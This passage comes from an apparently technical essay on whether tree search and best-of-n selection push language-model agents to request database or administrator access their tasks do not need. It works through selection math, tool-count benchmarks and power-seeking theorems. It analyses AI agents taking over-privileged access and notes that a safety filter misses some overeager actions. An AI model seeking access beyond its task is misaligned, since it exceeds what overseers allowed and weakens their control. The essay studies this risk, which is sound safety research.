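If the score ranks the step first whenever it appears, these are also the probabilities that the search takes it. If the score ranks it last, the search takes it only when every sample is that step, which happens about three times in ten million with five samples and a step the model proposes 5% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore gives the score more influence over which step the search takes.

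The effect of selection also compounds over unlikely steps. Suppose the agent must first request access and then choose master credentials over limited ones, and the model makes each choice 5% of the time. A single run does both in 0.25% of cases. If the search draws five samples at each point and the score favours both choices, it does both in about 5% of cases, and with 20 samples, in 41%.

Putting the benchmark rates into this formula would be a mistake, because they don't show how a model's requests are spread across tasks. A model that requests access in 5% of tasks might have a 5% chance of asking in every task, in which case drawing more samples raises the share of tasks where it asks at least once. Another model with the same rate might always ask in 5% of the tasks and never in the rest, so more samples would change nothing.

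The benchmarks all ran models at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most likely next word, so each scenario shows only the model's preferred step. Searches use a higher temperature to get varied candidates. At that setting, a model whose preferred step is always the form might request database access in one sample out of a hundred or one out of three, and neither ToolPrivBench nor its follow-up measures how often.

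The search also changes what the model reads before it proposes an action. In a single run, earlier errors stay in the record, and they cause much of the escalation. If a search returns to the starting state and samples again, the model no longer sees those errors, so it should propose higher-privilege tools at a rate closer to its error-free rate. For Qwen3-8B, that would mean 8.1% instead of 56.6%. LATS loses part of this advantage because its reflections add notes about failed attempts to later prompts.

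#### Keeping the most frequent proposals

Koh and colleagues add a filter between sampling and search. From each page they draw 20 outputs at temperature 1, count the actions in them and branch on the five most frequent. On a page with many plausible actions, this removes rare ones. If a request for access has a 5% probability and five other actions share the rest equally, each of those five appears about four times in 20 samples. The request appears once on average and is usually dropped.

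The filter has much less effect when the model proposes only a few different actions. If there are fewer than six, they all survive, so a request with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample has a 64% chance of staying in. The search then queues every candidate from a page at the same score and doesn't use proposal frequency again, so the request has the same priority as an action that the model proposed 18 times.

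Their sampling setting provides another, weaker filter. It limits each word to the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. If the whole choice depended on one word and the form had a 95% chance, the request would never appear. But the model reasons in writing before it acts, so the choice is spread over many words, and any of them could lead to the request.

Developers have good reason to try more candidates. When Koh and colleagues cut their one-step search from five candidates to three, its success rate fell from 32.0% to 26.0%. A wider search finds more of the useful steps that the model rarely proposes, but also more of the rare requests for access.

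Repeated sampling also weakens filters that check each action before it runs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites a two-stage filter from Anthropic that missed 17% of a curated set of 52 overeager actions. If its misses were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of five different overeager proposals got past it. The misses probably cluster around similar actions, so 61% is only a rough estimate.

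### A ceiling on the departure

Researchers usually measure how far selection moves an agent from its underlying model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each step, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the step's probability after selection and its probability under the model alone. It then averages these logarithms over the steps that selection produces. If selection changes nothing, the result is zero. For a search that draws $n$ samples and takes the one with the highest score,

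$$D(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_n(a)\ln\frac{\pi_n(a)}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of step $a$ under the model alone and $\pi_n(a)$ is its probability after selection. The limit is 0.81 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for five samples and 2.05 for twenty.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. The proof assumes that the samples are independent, no two outcomes have the same score, and the number of possible outcomes is finite.

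The limit is close to the true divergence when samples rarely repeat, as with long pieces of text, but well above it when they repeat often. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as the number of samples increases. An agent choosing among six tools will often sample the same choices, so selection probably shifts its behaviour much less than the formula allows.

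Selection can make a risky step much more likely while the divergence stays small. If choosing among five samples raises the probability of a request for access from 5% to 23%, and leaves the balance among the other steps unchanged, the divergence is only 0.18 nats. Divergence also doesn't depend on which steps become more likely, so a search that favours correct arithmetic can diverge from its model as much as one that favours administrator rights. Taking the best of $n$ samples can make any particular step at most $n$ times as likely, which is a simpler and more useful limit for that step.

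Beirami and colleagues extend their result to a procedure that draws $n$ continuations, keeps the best, and repeats from there, which they describe as a simple form of tree search. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step. With five samples, each term is at most 0.81 nats on average, so the average total for a five-step path is at most about 4.05 nats.

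Suppose instead that the agent makes five complete attempts of five steps each and keeps the best one. It draws 25 steps either way, but the limit for choosing among complete attempts is still 0.81. To raise that limit to 4.05, the agent would have to choose among about 155 complete attempts. For the same number of proposals, choosing at every step can therefore move the agent much further from what the model would normally do.

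This result applies to a search that commits to its best candidate at each step. It does not strictly cover LATS or the web search by Koh and colleagues, which return to earlier states and compare whole branches. A cruder limit still holds for a single tree that draws five independent samples from each state it expands. A path enters the tree only if each of its steps is among the five samples drawn at that point, so search can make a five-step path at most $5^5$, or 3,125, times as likely as it would be without search. This limit still allows large departures from what the model proposes, but search will use them to gain access only if its scores favour states with more access.

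## When more options really do raise the chance of success

As the manager example showed, a search can favour a state with more access even when its scores are exactly right. Extra options can never lower the chance of success for an agent that plans perfectly, but real agents don't plan perfectly, and in many experiments they do worse with more tools.

### The copying argument

Take two states, $s$ and $s'$, with the same task and the same number of steps left. Suppose that everything the agent can do from $s$ it can also do from $s'$, with the same results, and that this remains so after each step it takes. For instance, $s'$ might be the same as $s$ except that the agent has database access. Let $V^*$ be the best achievable success, which is the true value when the agent continues in the best possible way:

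$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(s)$$

Then

$$V^*(s')\ge V^*(s)$$

This holds because an agent starting from $s'$ can ignore the extra options and follow the best plan from $s$. Every step is still available and has the same results with the same probabilities, so the plan succeeds with probability $V^*(s)$. The best plan from $s'$ is at least as good.

Database access raises the best achievable success only if some plan that uses it beats every plan that doesn't. If the form always worked, the states with and without access would both have a value of 1, and a search with exact scores would rank them equally. The choice would then depend on how the program breaks ties. Python's `max` function, for example, returns the first of several equal items, so the agent might get access merely because the model listed that request first. If the program chose at random between two tied routes, the agent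 would take unneeded access half the time, even though the scores didn't favour it.

The premise about equal results can fail too. For example, if an administrator's account triggers a second approval for every form, the agent can't copy the old plan. The argument also leaves out what it takes to get from one state to the other.

### Flexibility and waiting in economics

Economists worked out a similar idea for people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. In the theory of Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined may be strictly better than either one alone. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, gives Kreps's formula for the value of a menu $A$, which in slightly different notation is

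$$V(A)=\sum_{\theta}\mu(\theta)\,\max_{x\in A}u_{\theta}(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, $\mu(\theta)$ is its weight, and $u_\theta(x)$ is how much someone with that taste likes item $x$. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak on the night, and values the dish they want at 1 and the other at 0. A restaurant that serves only one of the two is worth 0.5, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 1. A dish that the diner would never pick adds no value.

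For an agent, the uncertain tastes become uncertain circumstances, such as whether the form will work. Database access is then valuable to the extent that the agent may find itself in circumstances where access is the best route. (Averaging over many possible *goals*, as the power-seeking theorems do, is a different matter, because an agent changing one record has only one goal.)

The maximum in the formula assumes that the person will choose well later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the theory to allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by having fewer options. For example, a dieter might pick a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. Similarly, an agent that tends to misuse a tool may do better without it.

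Another branch of economics studies the value of delay. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) analysed an irreversible investment whose costs and benefits keep changing. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to see how they change first. Under reasonable assumptions, they found that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. The manager change offers a similar choice, because an agent that tries the form first finds out whether it needs database access before using a step to get it.

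### The manager change with more steps

If the agent submits the form on each of its $k$ remaining steps, it fails only if all $k$ submissions fail, so it succeeds with probability $1-0.3^k$. If it spends the first step getting access, it has $k-1$ writes left and succeeds with probability $1-0.1^{k-1}$. If it submits the form once and gets access only if that fails, it succeeds with probability $1-0.3\times0.1^{k-2}$ for $k\ge 2$.

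| Steps left | Form each time | Access first | Gain from access first | Form once, then access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.900 | −0.010 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.017 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.9976 | 0.9999 | 0.0023 | 0.9997 |

Getting access first lowers the chance of success when few steps are left. It helps most with three steps left, and with more steps than that, the gain shrinks. A search with exact scores picks the better option however small the gain, so with five steps left it would still take database access for an improvement of less than a quarter of a percentage point. A coarser score might not show the difference. Scores from the judge that Koh and colleagues used, averaged over 20 answers, move in steps of 2.5 points, which is more than the largest gain in the table.

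As the last column shows, trying the form first with four steps left lowers the agent's chance of success only from 99.9% to 99.7%, and in 70% of cases the agent never asks for access. A search that scores plans only by their chance of success would still reject this one.

Retries and permissions partly substitute for each other. If an agent already has database access, that access raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points with one step left, 8 with two and 2.6 with three. A second try adds 21 points for an agent using the form but only 9 for one using the database. One database write reduces the chance of failure about as much as 1.9 form submissions do, since $\ln 0.1/\ln 0.3\approx1.9$. Having access is therefore more valuable when fewer steps remain, but an agent with too few steps left has no time to get it.

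Additional tools also helped agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave such agents 158 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. For example, installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four actions on the screen but only one tool call. With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%. Qwen2.5-VL gained 4.4 percentage points from the tools with 15 steps and only 0.9 with 50, which is the expected pattern if tools and steps substitute for each other. But the differences for that model are small, and Claude 4 Sonnet still gained 3.2 points with 50 steps.

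### When the form is down for the day

These figures all assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that the form is down all day on 30% of days and always works on the others. A single submission still succeeds 70% of the time, but retrying that day doesn't raise the chance of success, because if the first submission fails, the rest will too. With two steps left, getting access first now succeeds 90% of the time and staying with the form 70%. When failures were independent, staying with the form was slightly better.

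The right response to an error therefore depends on its cause. Suppose the first submission has failed and two steps remain. Submitting twice more succeeds 91% of the time if failures are independent, but never if the form is down. Getting access and writing once succeeds 90% of the time in either case. An agent that gives an outage probability $p$ should compare $0.91(1-p)$ with 0.90, so getting access is the better choice once $p$ exceeds about 1.1%. Such a small suspicion can reverse the ranking because the two routes are almost equally likely to succeed when failures are independent.

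A shared cause of failure can also make extra access or extra steps useless. If the form and the database run on the same broken server, neither route works, so the state with access is worth no more than the state without it. If the agent receives the wrong credentials, every write fails however many steps it has left.

### Agents that use extra tools badly

The copying argument applies to the best possible plan, but a search has to rely on a fixed model to propose actions. Giving that model another tool changes what it is likely to propose, and can make its proposals worse. Suppose the agent has one step left and can only submit the form, which works 70% of the time. If we add a tool for writing notes on an employee's profile, which can't change the manager, and the model picks it by mistake one time in five, the chance of success falls to 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, even though the best plan still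 succeeds 70% of the time.

A wide search recovers most of that loss. If it draws five independent candidates, at least one will be the form in more than 99.9% of cases, and the search will pick it if the score is accurate. Extra tools may therefore harm a search less than they harm a single run. This conclusion is derived, and it depends on the useless tool scoring lower than the form.

Retries also help only an agent that uses them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, found that some models, GPT-5 in particular, gave up after temporary errors and described the task as impossible. If an agent always stops at the first error, having ten retries left doesn't raise its chance of success. A score learned from that agent's past attempts would ideally reflect this, since those attempts show how the agent uses its options rather than how a perfect planner could use them.

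### What happens when the list of tools grows

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement, using 36 families of office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. Within each family, the researchers kept the request, the facts and the correct answer the same and changed how many tools the model could see. The model always had the tools it needed. The extra tools were similar but searched a different workspace, region or collection, and they never returned a record.

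Increasing the list from 8 tools to 128 lowered the success rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points across 21 configurations (each a model with its service and settings). In those runs, the program removed the unneeded tools once the model called one of the right ones. When the full list stayed visible, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

Most of the loss came from a 1,024-token limit on each response, which for many models included their reasoning. When given 128 tools, some models used all their tokens before calling one, which ended the run. In the six configurations that hit the limit most often, raising it to 16,384 tokens reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. In the eight configurations that never hit it, scores changed by at most 2.8 points, at least when the list of tools narrowed after the first correct call.

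The limit doesn't explain every loss, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points while hardly ever reaching it. When the list narrowed, GPT-5.6 Luna never reached the limit and lost no points, but it lost 16.7 points when the list stayed long.

The copying argument nearly held for the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well with 8 and 128 tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 did no worse with 128. But GLM-5.3 lost more than 50 points under the original limit. For GLM-5.3, a state with 128 visible tools has a lower true value than one with 8, so a search with accurate scores would avoid it.

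A list of tools can become too long for an agent to use. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent based on a Qwen model completed 90% of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools, but none with 2,000, because the tool descriptions no longer fitted into the model's context. It completed 90% with the same 2,000 tools when it called them through code it wrote. Ten tasks are too few to reveal a modest decline between 42 and 200 tools.

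#### Choosing badly from a short list

Even short lists can cause mistakes. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% against 60.9%, on requests where the right tool was in the list but not at the top. These figures don't measure whether the agent finished the task.

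GitHub reports that cutting its coding assistant's default set of tools from about 40 to 13 raised success rates by two to five points on programming benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the full set, the agent ignored explicit instructions and made unnecessary tool calls. GitHub was assessing its own product. The agent with the smaller set could also open further groups of tools when it needed them, so the experiment mostly changed which tools the model saw first.

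Powerful general-purpose tools can also make results worse. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested four models on editing documents, both by writing out the new version and by using tools to read files, write files and run code. Documents edited with the tools were about 6% more degraded on average. Using the tools took 8 to 12 calls per task, and the models read two to five times as much text. The software around the models was basic, and the tasks left out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, which are some of the cases where code helps most.

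Other results are harder to interpret. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 with one available tool to 62.3 with seven, but the scenarios with more tools may have been harder. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) added five irrelevant tools to the ones a mathematics problem needed. Claude 4.6 fell from 98.4% to 97.8% and the older GPT-4o-mini from 57.9% to 55.3%, while GPT-5 stayed at 99.2%. GPT-5's result reveals little about how it chooses among tools, because it solved about 95% of the problems without calling any.

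#### When extra tools open a new route

Most of these experiments add tools that are useless for the task, so they can measure the harm from a longer list but not its benefits. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring both. They wrote 250 tasks for real tools and judged only the outcome, so an agent could succeed by a route they had not foreseen. Each model worked first with the smallest set of tools the task's author considered sufficient, then with more than 220 tools, and finally, if it could handle them, with more than 550.

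| Model | Smallest set | 220+ tools | 550+ tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8% | 32.2% | could not run |

Qwen gained more than eight points from the first expansion. Lei and colleagues suggest that the larger set let capable models find solutions that the smallest set had ruled out. With 550 tools, the drawbacks of the long list outweighed any such gain. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. In *GatewayBench* (2026), for example, GPT-5.1's success rate stayed roughly flat as the number of irrelevant tools rose from 158 to 358.

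Removing tools can do far more damage than adding them. The tasks in *ComplexMCP* draw on more than 300 tools, many of which work only after another tool has been used. For example, sending a message may first require looking up the recipient and lifting a block. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of the 47 tasks when shown every tool, but 13.5% when a program showed it only the 30 that best matched the wording of the request, probably because the program often left out the preparatory tools. The larger set did better, as one would expect from the copying argument.

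#### More permissions with the same list

None of these experiments increased an agent's authority while keeping its list of tools the same, so they don't show whether extra permissions lower success in the way that extra tools can. Suppose the agent in the manager example already sees the database tool but lacks the credentials for it. Granting the credentials gives the model no more tool descriptions to read. If it keeps making the same calls, some that used to fail will now work, which raises its chance of success without improving its planning. But the credentials would also allow mistaken writes that the database used to reject, and some of those could ruin the task. The net effect depends on how often the model's blocked calls were the right ones.

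## What the power-seeking theorems say about a search on one task

Whether database access helps with the manager change depends on how many steps are left. The power-seeking theorems make a more general claim, that for most goals an agent could have, the best plan keeps options open. But a search over an agent's steps has only one goal, which may not be one of those goals, so we still have to do the arithmetic for each task.

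### POWER as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* models an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent collects these rewards as it goes, with each later step counting for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The POWER of a state, in capitals to mark the technical term, is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

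For a reward function $R$ drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$, $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward that the best plan collects from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can't affect because it is already there, and averages the result over all the reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

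Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, or 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. With $n$ such states, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$, so each extra state adds less than the one before. POWER is calculated like Kreps's value of a menu, but averages over goals instead of tastes.

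### What "most reward functions" means

These POWER values depend on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in it rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. The theorems avoid this dependence by counting rearrangements of rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

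| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Right is best in four of the six rows. In the other two, the ghost is worth most. In either of those rows, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each row in which death is best therefore yields two in which survival is best, and the four rows produced this way are all different. The argument works for any three different numbers.

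In the theorems, "most" always refers to a count over the rearrangements of a reward function. If the agent's possible futures from one state include a relabelled copy of its possible futures from another, then among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many give the first state more POWER as give it less. A similar result covers which step is best, but it needs further conditions because the best step does not always lead to the state with more POWER. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Requesting database access with too few steps left looks like a similar detour.

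The count also gives every rearrangement equal weight, although people are far more likely to write some reward functions than others. The paper acknowledges this and notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### One task is one row of the table

A search working on the manager change has a single reward function, which corresponds to one row of the table. It gives 1 if the record shows the new manager and 0 otherwise. You can't tell which way a particular row goes just from knowing that four of the six rows go right.

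The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in two papers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he notes that an agent maximises the reward it expects, and that this expectation already includes any uncertainty about the reward, so the rearrangements have no further influence on what the agent does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent shuts down, even though most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on.

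*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* correctly states that its results cover individual reward functions as well as distributions, but the result for an individual reward function concerns rearrangements of that function. With two steps left, the form beats the access route by 91% to 90%, whatever is true of other goals.

A pass-or-fail task raises another problem for the swapping argument, though this is an inference that none of these papers draws. The form and the direct write earn the same reward, so swapping their values leaves the reward function unchanged, and the argument gives no reason to expect one route over the other.

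### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The original theorems assume an agent that always finds the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli drop that assumption. They consider any procedure that takes an input $\theta$ and ends, with some probability, in one of two sets of outcomes, $A$ or $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if rearranging the input turns every preference for $A$ into a preference for $B$. If $n$ rearrangements do this without ever producing the same input twice, then among the rearrangements of any input

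$$\#\{\theta: p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta: p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

where $p(B\mid\theta)$ is the probability of ending in $B$ given that input. In the Pac-Man example, $A$ is the ghost, $B$ is the two fruits and $n$ is 2.

Many procedures meet this condition. One that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, whatever its input, without pursuing any goal. So a tendency in this sense can arise simply because there are more outcomes of one kind. A procedure that always walks into the ghost fails the condition, because no input changes what it does.

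Learning algorithms can also fail to be retargetable. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN couldn't learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions that Turner and Tadepalli considered, so changing the reward couldn't retarget it to other rooms. They expect Go-Explore, which explores much better, to be highly retargetable. They expect the same of planning algorithms that reliably find high-scoring results, and mention that an exhaustive tree search to a fixed depth would find the best one.

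This brings the theory closer to language-model agents, because developers build one search and users redirect it by typing a different instruction, which serves as $\theta$. The rearranged goals are partly real for a general-purpose search, since the same program receives thousands of different tasks, though Thorstad can fairly object that they are hypothetical for a single agent.

### Checking the premises against best-first search

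Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss language-model agents, so applying their definitions to Koh and colleagues' tree search for web agents is an inference, and its four premises need checking.

#### The range of instructions

Suppose an office system holds twelve records. A form always works for changing two of them, but changing any of the other ten requires database access. Each of twelve instructions names a different record to change. A perfect search gets database access for ten of the instructions and not for the other two, a five-to-one majority of the kind the theorem describes.

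But those ten tasks need the access. Over-privileged selection can only happen on the other two, where the form is enough. If we restrict the instructions to those two, swapping in a database-only record takes us outside the permitted inputs, which the theorem does not allow. ToolPrivBench, where a lower-privilege tool can always do the job, contains only tasks like these two. The retargetability result therefore supports the idea that access is useful across many tasks, but not claim (c), that a search takes access its task does not need.

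Real instructions also aren't all equally common. If 95% of requests concern the two ordinary records, a perfect search will rarely ask for access, however many records the database holds.

#### Limited proposals

If the proposing model never suggests requesting access, then the search, like DQN, can't reach the database under any instruction. More plausibly, the model suggests access for some instructions and not for others, or the filter that keeps only the five most frequent proposals removes the request on a crowded page. Even one such failure breaks the premise, because the definition covers every input that leads to $A$. The majority could still favour the same outcome, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

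#### Shallow depth

The web search looks at most five steps ahead. If getting access takes three steps and changing a record through the database takes another three, all ten database records are out of reach and $B$ is empty.

A full tree five steps deep, with five candidates at each point, has 3,906 states, and the search scores at most 20 of them. Its results therefore depend heavily on which branches score well early on.

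#### Approximate scores

Turner and Tadepalli's result can still apply when the scores contain errors. It covers any choice that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, even a rule that always picks the worst. But the errors must change with the values, so that if the cherry and the ghost swap values, their scores swap too.

A prompted judge may not behave like this, because its scores also depend on what is on the page. Suppose a judge adds 6 points to the ghost in every row of the Pac-Man table. The ghost then scores 16, 11 or 6, and the search goes left in four of the six rows, which reverses the majority. With a bonus of 11, the search would always go left.

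By the same reasoning, a judge that gave every state with administrator access a fixed bonus could steer the search toward that access on all kinds of tasks. That is the behaviour claim (b) describes, and the theorems neither predict it nor rule it out.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are often more retargetable. If they are right, better proposals, deeper trees and more accurate scores would all bring a search closer to meeting the premises of their theorems. The twelve-record example suggests that the search would then get access more reliably on the tasks that require it.

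### Counting states and choosing goals

The theorems also depend on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

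One response is to accept this, in which case designers have an easy way to lure agents out of trouble. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the same is true in the original argument about shutdown.

Office software often has tools that can produce many final states irrelevant to the task. Every different note an agent could write on an employee's profile produces a different final state, so simply counting final states would favour the notes tool over both the form and the database. When the task is to change the employee's manager, a search with accurate scores gives all those notes a value of zero and ignores them.

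A defender could count kinds of outcome instead of individual states. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where they attach rewards to four kinds of item rather than to every possible screen. Counting kinds would deal with the notes, but somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the majority can depend on that decision.

Thorstad's other main objection is about where goals come from. He compares the agent to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the person's values so that they favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Likewise, giving an office agent five more administrator tools doesn't make its developers more likely to reward using them.

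He also distinguishes between what would help a goal and what an agent will pursue. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. This distinction is less reassuring for a search scored only on task success, because the score includes nothing that would count against gaining access. Any restraint has to come from the proposing model, limits on access, or a change to the score.

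#### Goals that training leaves open

One reply to Thorstad is that training shapes an agent's goals only in the situations covered in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the set of goals that fit everything an agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

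Krakovna and Kramar then place such an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. A goal that fits the agent's training still fits if the rewards of states it never visited in training are rearranged, so the swapping argument applies to those rewards. If there are $n$ states that the agent can reach and return to often enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown, apart from ties. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

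The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit the training. It also assumes a finite environment, no negative rewards, a high weight on later rewards, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications for future work to relax.

Two of the theorems' assumptions fit a search on one task badly. The theorems assume a goal picked at random, but the instruction and the scoring rule set the search's goal. The proof also relies on states that give a reward on every visit, whereas the manager change gives a reward once and then the attempt ends. The paper is more relevant to a value estimate learned from past attempts, because many different estimates can fit the same attempts and still disagree about states those attempts never reached.

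### When power does predict a choice

Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who asked which aims would be useful to agents if we assume very little about what they want. By Thorstad's account, Gallow found only a few: preserving options, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that an agent can be biased toward preserving its options without being biased toward making them as likely as possible to remain. On that view, an agent might avoid giving up database access it already has but make no effort to protect that access.

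Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a larger part of the original claim. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the other's set in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and will even accept some risk to reach it.

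A search would take such risks too. With two steps left, the manager change has a 99% chance of success with database access and 91% without it. If a search with exact scores could get access without using a step, it would therefore accept any risk of ruining the task below about 8%, since 0.91/0.99 is roughly 0.92.

Gallow has complained that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial, because extra abilities can't hurt an agent that gives up nothing to get them. Tarsney quotes the complaint and concedes that real options rarely contain one another, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. The manager change is an example once getting access takes a step. With two steps left, the access route can't match the form's chance of success, but it may allow edits that the form doesn't, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

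Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. In a version of his proof with three outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out one outcome, which makes the other two equally likely. In the second position, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 60%, which leaves 20% for each of the others.

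An agent that accepts any outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance of success is 80%. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 60% rather than 50%. Which position has more power therefore depends on the kind of goal the agent has. A search has a known goal, so the chance of success already ranks the two positions and a separate measure of power adds nothing.

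Tarsney finds that power predicts an agent's behaviour well, even if its goal is unknown, in one case, when the agent can gain absolute power or come close to it. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that maximises expected utility can do no better, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as good. He expects this case to matter less in a world where many parties hold power and seeking it is risky or requires sacrifices.

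His argument suggests looking for single permissions that, in a search, would make nearly every task succeed. If one administrator account could complete almost any instruction on a company's network, a search with accurate scores would rank states with that account near the top on almost every task. It would steer the agent towards getting the account whenever the ordinary route was less reliable and enough steps remained to get and use it.

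## How value estimates are made, and what they register about options

If a search's scores were exact, gaining an administrator account would raise a state's score by exactly as much as it raised the chance of success. Published searches use estimates, so a new permission may leave the score unchanged, raise it by the right amount or raise it too much. Which of these happens depends on what information goes into the score and what its designers built it to predict.

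### What a prompted judge has to go on

Koh and colleagues gave their judge the task, recent screenshots, the agent's actions so far, the current web address and any answer the agent had produced. Their prompt divides tasks into three types. A request for information succeeds only if the agent stops with the right answer. A request to find a page succeeds only if the agent has opened it. A request to change something succeeds only if the agent has committed the change, so a review that it has written but not posted counts as a failure.

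The prompt contains no question about what the agent could still do. In the manager change, the record has not changed when the agent gets database access, so a judge that follows its instructions has to call the attempt a failure so far. Access can raise the score only if the judge thinks it puts the agent on the right track, and then only to 0.5.

This ceiling makes the score a poor guide to probability. With two steps left, the true value is 91% without access and 99% with it, but if the model rates both states as on the right track in all 20 answers, both score 0.5. A state can score higher only if the model rates the task as finished in some of the answers. In one of the published runs, the search used up its budget and committed to a path that scored 0.68 and turned out to be correct. For the average to be that high, the model must have rated the task as finished in at least seven of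 the 20 answers.

The judge can also exaggerate small differences, as in the earlier web-search trace. Its scores for two unfinished states can differ by as much as 0.5, even if their true values are only eight points apart.

Access can affect the score only if it appears in the screenshots or the list of actions, and even then it may not look relevant. The instructions for the web agents mention a page that lists the account names and passwords for the test sites. An agent that opens this page gains options on several sites at once. This is progress if the task requires logging in. Otherwise, the judge has to treat the passwords as irrelevant. Koh and colleagues don't report how the judge scored such states.

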